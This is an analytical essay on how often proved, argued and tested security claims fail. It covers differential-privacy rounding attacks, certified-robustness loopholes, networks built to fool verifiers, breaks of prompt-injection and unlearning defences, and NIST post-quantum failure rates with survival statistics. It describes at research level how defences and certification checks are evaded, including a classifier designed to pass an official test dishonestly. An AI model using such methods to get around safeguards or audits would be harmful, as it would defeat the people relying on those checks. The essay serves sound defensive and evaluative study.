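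Noise generated by real software has similar gaps in its last digits. In one of Mironov's examples, the true answer is either 0 or 1. An output of 1.5 + 2 × 2⁻⁵² can occur only if the true answer is 1, and the next larger floating-point number can occur only if it is 0. A single such output violates the guarantee for every value of ε, because its probability is zero under one answer and no multiple of zero can match its positive probability under the other. All four general-purpose privacy systems available to the public in 2012 were vulnerable, including some whose designers had blocked leaks through running time.

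Mironov proposed a repair and proved that it works, but researchers kept finding related flaws. *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated a similar attack on Gaussian noise, including in privately trained deep-learning models. *How to Break, Then Fix, Differential Privacy on Finite Computers* (Desfontaines and Haney, 2023) presented another class of attacks that affected several open-source libraries. Slides published by USENIX list OpenDP as repaired, SmartNoise Core as abandoned without a repair, and Diffprivlib as still vulnerable, with a fix only for Laplace noise.

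Rounding affects robustness certificates too. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* describes a search for adversarial examples just inside the certified radius, among images that differ only in the last digits of their pixel values. The search succeeded more than 50% of the time on random linear classifiers and up to 15% of the time on a neural network for handwritten digits. For those figures, the researchers measured the size of each change with ordinary software. When they required the exact size to be within the radius, the rates were lower but still above zero.

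Some rounding errors were large enough that the attack could still succeed after the researchers reduced the radius by 0.1. Errors at the thirteenth decimal place matter less, because an attacker gains little from an adversarial example just inside the radius when a barely larger change would be outside the guarantee anyway. The researchers recommend calculating the radius with interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible error at each step.

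Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier whose certified guarantee fails because of rounding. It subtracts 210/255 from a pixel, adds it back, and checks whether the result exactly equals the original value. The check practically always succeeds if the pixel was 210/255 plus noise, but only 46% of the time if it was 0 plus noise. The smoothed classifier therefore gives different answers at 210/255 and at 0, which are about 0.82 apart, although the usual procedure certifies that the answer stays the same within a radius of 1.26.

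The theorem assumes that noisy copies of two nearby images are hard to tell apart, but here rounding leaves information about which image each copy came from. Voráček and Hein extended the trick to 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, all of which received a certificate of radius 3 despite having an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could use such a classifier to pass an official test, as car makers did with diesel emissions.

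They also supply a corrected procedure that adds almost no computing time for images. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, it gave nearly the same certificates as the flawed one, so rounding probably does little harm unless someone deliberately exploits it.

### Code that does not match the proof

Tramèr and colleagues open their 2022 privacy audit with a warning the computer scientist Donald Knuth once attached to some code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." An audit tests code by attacking it. In this one, they trained many models with a particular record and many without it, then tried to tell the two groups apart.

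An audit showed that a program with a claimed ε of 0.21 had a true value above 2.79, because a bug had made its noise far too small. The audit used 200,000 trained models, but 1,000 would have been enough to refute the claimed value with 99% confidence, and would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

The program's results had been suspiciously good, apparently beating the best earlier method by a factor of 30. Accuracy fell considerably once the noise was as large as the proof required. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes.

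Auditors can now test a guarantee by training a single model. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) describes an attacker who guesses which of many known records the model was trained on. In one example, 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510 showed that ε was at least 2.675. The older method of training many models still has an advantage. According to *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025), its estimate approaches the true ε if the auditor picks the right pair of datasets and trains enough models. Any audit gives only a lower limit on ε, so passing one shows only that a particular attack failed.

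Cebere and colleagues looked inside the programs instead. They ran each one on two datasets that differed in one record, forced the random noise to be the same both times, and checked that nothing else depended on the private data. Most of the faults they found were in the code around the noise rather than in the noise itself:

- SmartNoise SDK removed extreme values from the data, then calculated its answer from the original data anyway.
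- Synthcity could set the noise to zero under certain settings.
- MOSTLY AI's engine could run two private calculations on the same column and count the privacy cost of only one.

They stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so their 13 violations are not a full count. One of the bugs, in SmartNoise SQL, did not weaken privacy but made the program overstate how much privacy it had used. They found no violations in the code they tested from five other libraries, including OpenDP and JAX Privacy, and they recommend that engineers build on well-checked libraries instead of writing their own.

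### A proof about a slightly different calculation

The standard privacy proof for training covers the noisy sum of the gradients. Many programs then divide that sum by the batch size, either the actual size or the size expected from the number of records. In May 2026, Wang, Cui and colleagues pointed out in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that many papers had applied the proof for the sum to the divided version.

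If the number of records is secret, dividing by it leaks information about it, because the noise ends up 25% larger with four records than with five. Each model parameter gives an attacker one sample of that noise, so the difference is easier to detect in larger models. A million parameters are enough to measure the noise's typical size to within about 0.1%. Dividing by a fixed public number would be harmless, since anyone could do it afterwards.

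Wang and colleagues audited the training steps of four published methods on datasets of four and five records, and all four leaked more than their guarantees allowed. These are real violations, because a guarantee of differential privacy is supposed to hold for datasets of any size, but useful models are trained on far more records. Auditing large datasets took too much computation, so for the full MNIST training set of 60,000 images they instead calculated the privacy guarantee they could prove. For three of the four methods, it was noticeably weaker than the published claim, though that does not by itself show that more information leaks.

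This comes closer to a refuted proof than any of the other failures. The theorem about the sum is still true, so the case is best counted as a failure of the assumption that people run the procedure in the proof. By a stricter standard it would count as a break, because the privacy guarantee in the papers covered the whole procedure and a programmer who followed them exactly would still have got it wrong. As a simple remedy, Cebere and colleagues, who found the same fault in Meta's Opacus library, suggest that users either state the size of the dataset openly or spend some of the privacy budget on releasing a noisy version of it.

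### Verifiers and the networks people run

Some certificates come from a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network assigns the same class to all inputs near a particular one. Many verifiers pass ranges of values through the network. For example, if a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its weight is 2, its contribution lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The property holds if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

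Verifiers can contain errors. Voráček and Hein cite work, including *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), showing that rounding can cause some verifiers to issue false certificates. The affected verifiers use general-purpose solvers, which search for a counterexample to the property. Verifiers that instead pass ranges of values through the network can avoid the problem by always rounding the ends of each range outwards.

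Even a correct verifier may prove something about a different network from the one people use. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) explains that verifiers analyse an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, while the output of the network in use depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers. In standard double-precision arithmetic, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The order varies between chips and software, and can change from one run to the next.

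Szász and colleagues exploited such differences by building networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but change their answers when they detect the order or precision of the sums on a particular system. The attack misled every verifier they tested. Building such a network requires knowing a good deal about the system it will run on, and an honest designer has no reason to do it. The attack matters most when a buyer isn't sure the supplier can be trusted, which is also when a certificate would be most useful.

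### What the proved property leaves out

A certificate can also be correct but cover less than its users need. The certified radius in the earlier example was 0.64, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A typical ImageNet photograph has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. A change of 0.64 spread evenly over all of them alters each by less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps. Standard tests of robustness on ImageNet let an attacker change every number by four steps, which adds up to a distance of about 6.1, more than nine times the certified radius.

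The certificate also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, so a wrong answer can be certified. It does not cover a rotated picture or a sticker on a road sign. It applies to a classifier choosing from a fixed list of labels, whereas people now ask AI assistants open questions about pictures. No certificate covered the commercial assistants that Zhang and colleagues misled with altered pictures in 2026.

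A differential privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record. Mironov distinguishes guarantees for a whole person from guarantees for a single entry, such as one message. If ε is 0.21 per message and Ann wrote 20 messages, the limit for all 20 is 20 × 0.21, or 4.2, because each message can contribute a factor of e^0.21. A company can truthfully advertise only the per-message figure, even though the total is what matters to Ann.

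Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from learning general facts and applying them to individuals. A differentially private study can show that smokers are more likely to get lung cancer, and an insurer who knows that someone smokes can then draw conclusions about that person even if they weren't in the study. Exact unlearning has a similar limit, since it removes only the records that someone has identified.

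### The price

Smoothing works only if the classifier can recognise images under heavy noise, which reduces its accuracy. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
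| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These results date from 2019, when no other certified method worked on ImageNet, so they illustrate the trade-off rather than the best accuracy available today. Certification is also slow. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, certifying one photograph takes as much computing as classifying 100,000 photographs without a certificate.

Private training has a similar drawback, because more noise means less accuracy. A company can avoid much of the loss by choosing a large ε, which weakens the privacy guarantee, and still truthfully claim differential privacy. Google calls VaultGemma, a recent language model trained this way, "the world's most capable differentially private LLM". Users can't judge from the label alone how well the model protects anyone, because they also need to know ε, δ and what counts as one record.

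### Do proofs work, or do they move the failure?

Proofs are useful because their failures can be repaired properly. An engineer who corrects the wrong divisor in a privacy program regains protection against every attacker the theorem covers, and the corrected smoothing procedure adds almost no overhead. By contrast, Sabre's designers repaired their image defence three times, and each time their only evidence that it would hold was that known attacks failed. Proofs also make claims easier to refute, because an auditor can compare a measured ε with the stated one.

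The argument against relying on proofs is that failures move to the assumptions, where fewer people look for them. Four independently designed privacy systems had the same rounding flaw. The theorem was correct but assumed exact arithmetic, which nobody had listed as something users should check, so it didn't protect anyone whose data those systems exposed.

The theorems behind these guarantees have rarely been found wrong, but the software built on them often has bugs. Engineers can look for those bugs with audits and careful arithmetic, so a proved guarantee deserves much more trust when its code has passed such checks than when only the proof supports it.

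## What share of the claims was broken, and why

Five times, researchers have attacked every defence in a batch of published defences. They broke 10 of 10, 7 of 9 and 13 of 13 defences for image classifiers, then 12 of 12 and 8 of 8 for language models. In total, they broke 50 of 52, or 96%.

Removing the doubtful cases barely changes this figure. Protect AI's detector and prompt sandwiching appear in both language-model batches, and one method in the 2018 batch was not intended as a defence. Without the duplicates and that method, the tally is 47 of 49, still 96%. Counting only complete breaks lowers the figure more. At least four of the 50 broken defences (Defense-GAN, ME-Net, asymmetrical adversarial training and PIGuard) kept some of their protection, so attackers completely broke at most 46 of 52, or 88%.

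The 52 defences are far from a random sample of all defences, so 96% is not the failure rate of defences in general. If they were a random sample, the true failure rate would probably lie between 87% and 99%.

### How the sample went wrong

Attackers who hope to publish a break tend to pick defences that look weak or are widely used. Tramèr and colleagues limited this selection bias in 2020 by choosing for variety, but only the 2018 batch included every paper that met a stated rule. That batch also has the lowest failure rate of the five, at 7 of 9, or 6 of 8 without the doubtful case. Nine papers are too few to settle much, since a true rate anywhere from 40% to 97% could produce that result by chance.

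Failed attacks also tend to go unpublished. Suppose researchers seriously attack 100 defences and break 60. If they publish all 60 successes but only 10 of the 40 failures, readers see 60 breaks in 70 attempts, or 86%. Reporting on every defence in a batch, as Tramèr and colleagues did, removes this bias within the batch. A whole batch could still go unpublished because most of its defences held, although by now that result would be surprising enough to publish.

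The 52 results are also not independent, because many of the defences share ideas. All seven failures in 2018 came from obfuscated gradients, so one insight was enough to break them all. The range of 87% to 99% would therefore be too narrow even if the defences had been sampled at random.

One bias works in the other direction. Attackers have limited time, and a defence that survives one team may fall to the next.

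### More attacks than defences

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) argues that the field rewards attacks too generously. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. The imbalance was greater at security conferences (189 attack papers and 90 defence papers) than at AI conferences (332 and 297).

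Zhang also examined 21 other surveys and reports an average of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper across the 15 that allowed a comparison. A few surveys with far more attack papers than defence papers raise that average. Dividing the average number of attack papers per survey by the average number of defence papers gives about 1.4. The main count also depends on which reviews are included, since one cites 172 attacks and 5 defences and another cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. Zhang acknowledges that these figures measure what reviewers cite, which may differ from what the field produces.

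Many attacks target systems with no defence at all, so a surplus of attack papers doesn't mean that most defences have been tested. The surplus supports the suspicion that successful attacks are easier to publish than failed ones.

Zhang also complains that researchers test attacks under favourable conditions. An attack paper needs only one success against one version of one model, while readers expect a defence to work across many models and attackers without making the system much less useful. Zhang's example is gradient attacks in federated learning, which often work best on a single image.

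This complaint matters to a count of breaks only when the favourable conditions fall outside the threat model. A designer who promises protection against an attacker with full access to the model can't object when the attacker uses that access. But the complaint is partly valid for the two language-model batches, whose attackers had more access than outsiders usually get.

### How little the tally rules out

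Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the defences that nobody has tested. Let t be the share of all defences that someone has tested properly, and b the share of those that failed. The untested defences could all be sound, or they could all be broken, so the true failure rate lies between

t·b and t·b + (1 − t).

If researchers have tested a tenth of all defences and 96% of those failed, the true failure rate across all defences could be anything from about 10% to nearly 100%. The table shows how this range narrows as more defences are tested.

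| Share of defences tested | Lowest possible failure rate | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 48% | 98% |
| 90% | 86.4% | 96.4% |

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) collected 183 papers on defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and later triggers, for example with a small patch on a picture. It re-tested 16 defences, about one for every 11 papers. The defences it tried on harder data and against stealthier, adaptive attacks did substantially worse than published. The designers had almost never tried an adaptive attack themselves, and over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

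The low end of the range, near 10%, is hard to believe because almost every untested defence would have to work, even though their designers drew on the same ideas as those whose defences failed. If untested defences fail half as often as tested ones, the overall rate is about 53%, but this figure depends almost entirely on that assumption, for which there is no data.

### A pool fixed in advance

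A better method is to choose the whole group of claims before knowing which will fail, then follow all of them. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, did this for cryptography. In 2017 the US standards agency NIST published 69 complete submissions to a competition for encryption and signature systems meant to withstand quantum computers. Bernstein counted how many had failed by November 2023. Because NIST had fixed the list years earlier, he could not leave out inconvenient cases.

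Bernstein counts a system as broken if published work shows that defeating its promised protection takes less effort than trying every possible key of AES-128, a standard cipher. NIST had set that effort, which it estimated at about 2^143 basic operations, as the minimum strength. He judges each system by its original 2017 design, at the smallest size its designers proposed, and ignores later repairs and programming errors. If it is unclear how much effort an attack takes, he counts the system as unbroken.

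| Group | Systems | Broken | Share | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% | 36% to 60% |
| Unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% | 14% to 40% |
| NIST's choices for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% | 19% to 56% |

Researchers had demonstrated attacks on most of the broken systems, 20 of 33 by Bernstein's count. One of these systems was SIKE. NIST had advanced it to the fourth round a few weeks before two teams published fast attacks on it, one of which took about ten minutes on a single processor core.

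The rule lowers the count in one way and raises it in another. Treating unclear cases as unbroken lowers it, and the uncertainty can be large. The designers of Kyber, which later became a NIST standard, estimated that attacking its smallest version would take between 2^135 and 2^165 operations, a range that includes the 2^143 threshold. Testing only the smallest size raises the count, because some attacks don't work on larger ones.

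The last row of the table is odd because the systems NIST chose failed more often than the group it chose from. Of the 28 systems it kept, 10 had failed, compared with only 2 of the 20 it passed over. Bernstein calculates that random selection would have had less than a 1% chance of producing a result like this, but his calculation also requires the total number of failures to be low, which makes the result look less likely. If the total is fixed at 12 failures, a random choice of 28 systems would include at least 10 of them about 4% of the time.

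Even 4% exaggerates how unusual the result is, because some of the failures were related. Four of NIST's choices relied on the same kind of code and failed at the same time, and another two were versions of one design. Counting each of these groups once leaves 6 failures among 24 choices. A random selection would do that badly about 19% of the time, so NIST may have been unlucky.

Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured fast systems, which might be less secure, and that cryptographers may have examined the systems NIST chose more closely. The second possibility affects every count of this kind, because a known failure rate depends on how hard people have looked for flaws as well as how weak the systems are.

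### What has happened since 2023

In a separate NIST competition, expert reviewers missed a serious weakness for years. In May 2026, NIST (2026) advanced nine signature schemes, which are methods of proving who wrote a message, to a third round. One of them was HAWK. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that the company's AI model had found in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For a small version of the scheme, it reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover the key from 2^64 to 2^38.

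The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published it. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, so this is a partial break. HAWK was not among Bernstein's 69 systems, so his percentages don't change.

In June, four researchers had already proposed an attack on HAWK that would need only moderately more computation as keys got longer, provided that four unproved assumptions were true. They said they were not yet claiming a break. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes testing the idea over two days with the help of AI models. A key step worked in 17 of 2,467 attempts at a toy size and in none of 51 at twice that size.

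Zero successes in 51 attempts is weak evidence against the attack, since the earlier success rate predicts fewer than one success. The stronger evidence is that a number governing how many attempts the attack needs grew about 360-fold when the size doubled, while the claimed amount of computation allowed only about an eightfold increase. The researchers later accepted that one of their assumptions was invalid. A tally that counted their attack as a break in June would have been wrong.

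*Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) refuted another claim by HAWK's designers, that it provides certain extra protections. The refutation relies on the fact that HAWK's software hardly checks whether a public key is valid.

AI models may eventually make samples less biased, because they can attack every system in a pool instead of only the most tempting ones. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) contains 191 tasks, most drawn from four NIST competitions. By July 2026, leading models could solve a large majority of the easiest tasks, which involve systems with known practical breaks, but far fewer of the harder tasks.

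*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a similar test built from defences against adversarial examples. The researchers' AI agent broke 75% of the defences written as homework exercises but only 13% of those from real research, and a stronger model broke 21% of the research defences. Those results date from March 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Until automated attackers match the best human attackers, a defence that survives them may still be weak.

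### Why the claims failed

The failures in all seven families have a handful of causes. Some cases have more than one cause, and the table lists each case under the one that best explains it.

| Cause | Examples | Usual support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' tests were too weak to find the flaw | Sabre, RepNoise, nearly all of the 50 defences in the tally | Tests |
| The system only disguised what it was meant to hide or remove | NeuraCrypt, RMU | Tests or an argument |
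| The argument considered only some routes of attack | InstaHide, HAWK | An argument |
| The guarantee assumed something false in use | Secure aggregation, certificates that ignore rounding, enclaves open to physical attack | A proof or an argument |
| The code did not match the design | The privacy program with the wrong divisor, runc, NVIDIA's container software | Any |

Weak tests account for most of the failures, but only because researchers have mainly re-tested defences that were supported by tests. Weak tests explain why the designers believed in a defence that didn't work, but the defence itself often failed because of the second cause.

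HAWK is an example of the third cause. Its designers had estimated how much computation a particular attack on a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) would take. The successful attack used a hidden symmetry to turn the problem into one with far fewer dimensions. Saarinen notes that HAWK's designers already knew most of what the attack needed. InstaHide's designers made the same kind of mistake with their estimate of 10²⁸ steps.

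False assumptions are also common in cryptography, where proofs have a longer history. Bernstein's *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to blog, 2026) gives several examples. In one, a 2012 paper claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for a problem that later encryption systems relied on. Its proof assumed that certain other problems were hard, but later attacks weakened these so much that, according to Bernstein, no expert would now rely on them.

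In another case, the proof was too loose to support the promised strength. Bernstein showed that an attacker with very large but existing resources could decrypt one of 2^40 messages sent to a single public key of FrodoKEM, an encryption system. The designers renamed that version and published a revised one.

A proof can also apply only at sizes that nobody uses. Supporters of ML-KEM, the standard based on Kyber, cite a theorem that random instances of its underlying problem are as hard as the worst cases of a related problem. The best complete proof of this theorem needs lattices with well over 10,000 dimensions, but ML-KEM uses at most 1,024. The watermark by Gunn and colleagues had a similar gap.

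Bernstein campaigns for keeping older encryption alongside the new systems, and these examples support his case, so he is not a neutral observer. The examples are specific enough for others to check, but a collection of failures can't show how common failures are.

The fifth cause affects even software that its makers have tried to prove correct. *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (Bernstein, 2026) discusses libcrux, a cryptographic library advertised as "formally verified". In 2026 another researcher announced two vulnerabilities in its code for ML-DSA, a standard signature scheme. Neither let an attacker forge a signature on a new message, so Bernstein does not count them as severe. He also cites a study of 312 vulnerabilities in eight widely used cryptographic libraries, which classed only 27% as cryptographic. The rest were errors such as mishandled memory, which a proof about the mathematics would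 not have caught.

### Separate estimates for tested, argued and proved claims

The failure rate of built-in guarantees seems to depend heavily on what supports the claim, so a single base rate for all of them would be misleading. The estimates below apply to claims that skilled attackers seriously test. They involve judgement, and their ranges are wider than chance alone would require.

| Support for the claim | Most relevant count | Estimated failure rate |
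|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 50 of 52 overall, 7 of 9 in the one complete batch | 75% to 96% |
| An argument that breaking it means solving a hard problem | 33 of 69 post-quantum systems, 12 of the 48 that survived a round of review | 25% to 60% |
| A proof, considering only the theorem | No refutation of the two main theorems | A few per cent |
| A proof, considering the software that relies on it | Violations in up to 7 of 12 privacy libraries | 30% to 85% |

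The low end of the range for tested claims comes from the 2018 batch without its doubtful case, and the high end comes from the pooled tally. The range includes partial breaks, so the share of defences that became completely useless should be lower.

The range for argued claims comes from cryptography and may be too optimistic for machine learning. NIST's competition attracted experienced designers, and NIST told them exactly how strong their systems had to be, while InstaHide's designers never defined the privacy they promised. Both InstaHide and NeuraCrypt failed, but two failures out of two are compatible with a true failure rate as low as 16%, and both methods had drawn attention by issuing public challenges.

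We can learn very little about theorems by counting failures. If we treated the two theorems behind differential privacy and certified robustness as random trials, zero failures out of two would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 84%. The much lower estimate in the table relies on many people having checked both proofs step by step.

A new proof deserves less confidence. The cr.yp.to blog describes a 2021 claim that 1,460 dimensions were enough for a theorem of the kind cited for ML-KEM. The claim was based on a confusion between two versions of a lattice problem, which another researcher pointed out in 2023. Saarinen says that some conference papers now come with 50 pages of proofs that reviewers don't have to read.

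The last row of the table counts failed assumptions, not breaks. The row's range is wide because it comes from a single audit, which did not look for every bug.

The rows in the table come from different fields, with different designers and attackers, so comparing them does not show that proofs make systems safer. Bernstein pointed out in 2023 that even in cryptography nobody had measured the effect of proofs on security. Supporters of proofs cited isolated examples of attacks that a proof would have prevented. A well-known survey by critics listed failures of "provably secure" systems but did not count failures among systems without proofs.

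Sandboxes don't fit this classification well because a patch usually restores the guarantee. For software that developers keep repairing, escapes per year are more informative than the share of products that have ever failed.

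## How long the claims lasted

A failure rate depends on the date of the count. Nobody had publicly broken NeuraCrypt in July 2021, but by September it had failed completely. Time-to-break, the time from a claim's publication to its first public break, accounts for this and can help users decide how long to wait before relying on a new design. However, people can reasonably disagree about when that period starts and ends.

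### Starting and stopping the clock

InstaHide, which disguises private images by blending them, lasted between about a week and 138 days, depending on which of three plausible start dates is used. Its designers posted their paper online on 6 October 2020, and Carlini and colleagues published their attack 35 days later, on 10 November. Arora (2020), in *Instance-Hiding Schemes for Private Distributed Learning*, had already presented the method at a public seminar on 25 June, including the argument that an attacker would have to solve a hard computational problem. InstaHide lasted 138 days counting from that talk. It lasted about a week counting from the release of the designers' public challenge, which Carlini regards as their first claim that anyone could disprove.

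The duration also depends on which event counts as the end. Carlini and his co-authors sent the designers a draft of the attack on 3 November and a fully general solution to the challenge on 3 December. Counting from the June talk, these dates would give 131 or 161 days.

The usual dates sometimes give absurd results. Carlini posted his attack on Sabre on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the start of the conference that had accepted the Sabre paper, so counting from the conference would give a negative time. SIKE, the encryption system that failed weeks after NIST advanced it, entered NIST's competition in 2017 but relied on a method called SIDH from 2011. The claim lasted under five years if it is dated from SIKE's entry, or eleven if it is dated from SIDH.

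A repaired system can be counted as a new claim with its own time-to-break. Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* that a simple addition to InstaHide defeated the 2020 attack, and they broke the repaired version in the same paper. Counting that repair separately would add a second failure with a time-to-break of zero.

Each duration in the table runs from the date the designers first made the claim public to the first public break, even if that break was partial. For SIKE and HAWK, it runs from their submission to NIST. For censored cases, which nobody had broken by 5 December 2026, the table shows only a minimum duration.

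| Claim | Made public | First public break | Time-to-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuraCrypt | June 2021 | August 2021 | 2 months |
| PixelDefend | October 2017 | February 2018 | 3 months |
| InstaHide | June 2020 | November 2020 | 4.5 months |
| RMU | March 2024 | August 2024 (partial) | 5 months |
| RepNoise | May 2024 | October 2024 | 5 months |
| MCU | May 2026 | None yet | Over 6 months (censored) |
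| MELON | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 months |
| CaMeL, control flow only | March 2025 | None yet | Over 20 months (censored) |
| HAWK | June 2023 | July 2026 (partial) | 37 months |
| SIKE | November 2017 | July 2022 | 56 months |
| Certified radius, theorem only | February 2019 | None yet | Over 93 months (censored) |

All six broken machine-learning claims failed within eight months, while the two cryptographic ones lasted years. These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so the gap may be smaller in general. Some of the claims may have failed sooner than reported here if earlier attacks were overlooked.

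### Keeping the unbroken claims in the count

The eight broken claims lasted a median of five months, but this figure is a misleading summary of the table because it leaves out the three claims that have lasted. Those three could still be broken, and one of them, MCU, has existed for only about half a year.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Their usual solution is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which uses each case for as long as anyone observed it. The estimated share of claims still unbroken at age t is

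S(t) = product, over every age tᵢ up to t at which something broke, of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ).

Here nᵢ is the number of claims still unbroken and under observation just before age tᵢ, and dᵢ is the number that broke at that age.

The calculation starts with eleven claims. One breaks at two months, which leaves 10/11, or 91%, unbroken. One of the remaining ten breaks at three months, and multiplying by 9/10 gives 82%. The InstaHide break and the two breaks at five months lower the estimate to 55%. MCU then drops out of the count because nobody has observed it for longer. This doesn't change the estimate, but it leaves five claims in the count instead of six when MELON breaks at eight months. Multiplying 55% by 4/5 gives 44%.

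The estimate therefore falls below 50% at eight months, not five. It drops to 29% after HAWK and 15% after SIKE, but each of those drops is based on only two or three claims.

The method assumes that a claim which drops out of the count is as likely to be broken later as the others that reached the same age. This assumption would be false if, for example, new claims face much stronger attackers than old ones did.

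### The hazard rate in NIST's competition

A survival estimate shows how many claims are left. A hazard rate shows how fast the remaining ones are breaking. If the rate is constant over a period of T years, in which the number of unbroken systems falls from n₀ to n₁, it is

h = ln(n₀/n₁) / T.

The 69 systems submitted to NIST's post-quantum competition in 2017 suit this calculation well because the list was fixed in advance. Bernstein lists 21 that researchers had broken by the end of the first round, about 1.1 years later. Another 12 of the remaining 48 failed over the next 4.8 years.

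| Period | Unbroken at start | Unbroken at end | Hazard rate per year | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1.1 years | 69 | 48 | 0.33 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
| Next 4.8 years | 48 | 36 | 0.06 | 0.03 to 0.10 |

A hazard rate of 0.33 means about 28% of unbroken systems fail in a year, and a rate of 0.06 means about 6% do. Some failures came within about a month of the submission deadline. Researchers published attacks on at least four systems (HILA5, HK17, Lepton and McNie) before the end of 2017.

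A similar share of designs failed in the earlier competition that produced the AES cipher, where 5 of the 15 submissions were publicly broken within 12 months. From this, Bernstein (2024) estimates in *Cryptographic competitions* that about a third of new designs are publicly broken in their first year, a hazard rate of about 0.4. Bernstein says this estimate needs much more data, and chance alone would allow a true share anywhere from 12% to 62%. Still, two competitions about twenty years apart, for different kinds of cryptography, both had roughly a third of their entries broken in about a year.

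The range for the second rate in the table is too narrow, because the 12 later breaks came from only seven lines of attack.

### What a falling hazard rate shows

Bernstein judged each of these systems by its original design, so surviving another year did not make a system safer. The group of surviving systems changed as others were broken.

Suppose that 30 of the 69 designs are flimsy, with a hazard rate of 1 a year, and the other 39 are solid, with a rate of 0.03. The rate for the pool starts at 0.45. After three years, only one or two flimsy designs are likely to be left, and the pool's rate has fallen to about 0.07, although no design has become stronger. Survival is still useful information for a user, because a design that has lasted three years is much more likely to be solid.

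The rate can also fall because attackers lose interest. After the first round, the hazard rate was about 0.09 for the 28 systems that NIST kept and 0.02 for the 20 unbroken ones it dropped, perhaps partly because researchers had less reason to attack those. Bernstein points out that some attacks on the kept systems still applied to dropped ones, because several dropped systems closely resembled those that NIST kept.

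A low hazard rate is still a long way from zero. At 0.06 a year, a system that has survived the first round has about a 26% chance of failing in the next five years. Bernstein gives a formula for the share of survivors that are breakable. If p(M) is the share of designs publicly broken within M months, and p(∞) the share that someone will eventually break, then among designs that survive M months the breakable share is

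(p(∞) − p(M)) / (1 − p(M)).

In the NIST pool, 30% of the systems had been broken after the first round and 48% by November 2023, so at least a quarter of those that survived the first round were breakable. Nobody knows what share of the whole pool is breakable. One model that Bernstein discusses puts it at 100%, but he objects that this is hard to test, because its supporters can explain any unbroken system by saying that nobody has worked on it long enough.

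SIKE was broken in 2022, after its underlying method had survived for eleven years. Cloudflare and Google had used SIKE in a large experiment, and one advertisement had described it as "a decade unscathed". After the first attacks appeared, other researchers improved them until they could break the largest version, designed to withstand 2²⁵⁶ operations, in 11 seconds. The method's long survival meant only that nobody had published the right idea, since the attack was easy to carry out once someone had.

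A hash function computes a short fingerprint of a file and is supposed to make it impractical to find two files with the same fingerprint. For the hash function MD5, this claim lasted 12 years, from 1992 to 2004. Public records can lag behind what attackers know. In 2012, researchers found that malware called Flame had been exploiting this weakness in MD5 since at least 2010, using an unpublished variant of the attack. The public time-to-break is therefore an upper limit on how long a claim really held. Bernstein stresses that a system with an undiscovered flaw was never secure.

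### Calendar time and expert-hours

A claim that nobody attacks will survive indefinitely. The hazard rate can be divided into two parts:

breaks per year = hours of serious attack per year × chance of a break per hour.

Only the second part is evidence of the design's strength. Suppose two designs have both survived for five years, but experts have spent 100 hours attacking the first and 10,000 hours attacking the second. The evidence for the second is a hundred times stronger, because if every hour of attack had the same chance of success, 100 hours without success would be compatible with a chance of up to about 3% per hour, and 10,000 hours with a chance of up to about 0.03%.

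Security designs receive very different amounts of scrutiny. Carlini (2020) recorded his screen while he broke a defence against adversarial examples, which took two and a half hours. IBM reportedly spent 17 person-years, or roughly 30,000 working hours, examining the DES cipher in the 1970s. During the AES competition, European experts complained that the five finalists had received very little scrutiny by comparison. Final comments on those designs were due nine months after NIST chose them.

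Bernstein doubts that competitions always increase the attention that designs get, although they are meant to concentrate it. Competitions attract experts but also create dozens of new designs to examine, so each design may get no more attention than it would have otherwise. Several teams may also waste time on the same idea. eSTREAM, a competition for a type of cipher, took three years to choose eight winners and had to remove one five months later because someone had broken it.

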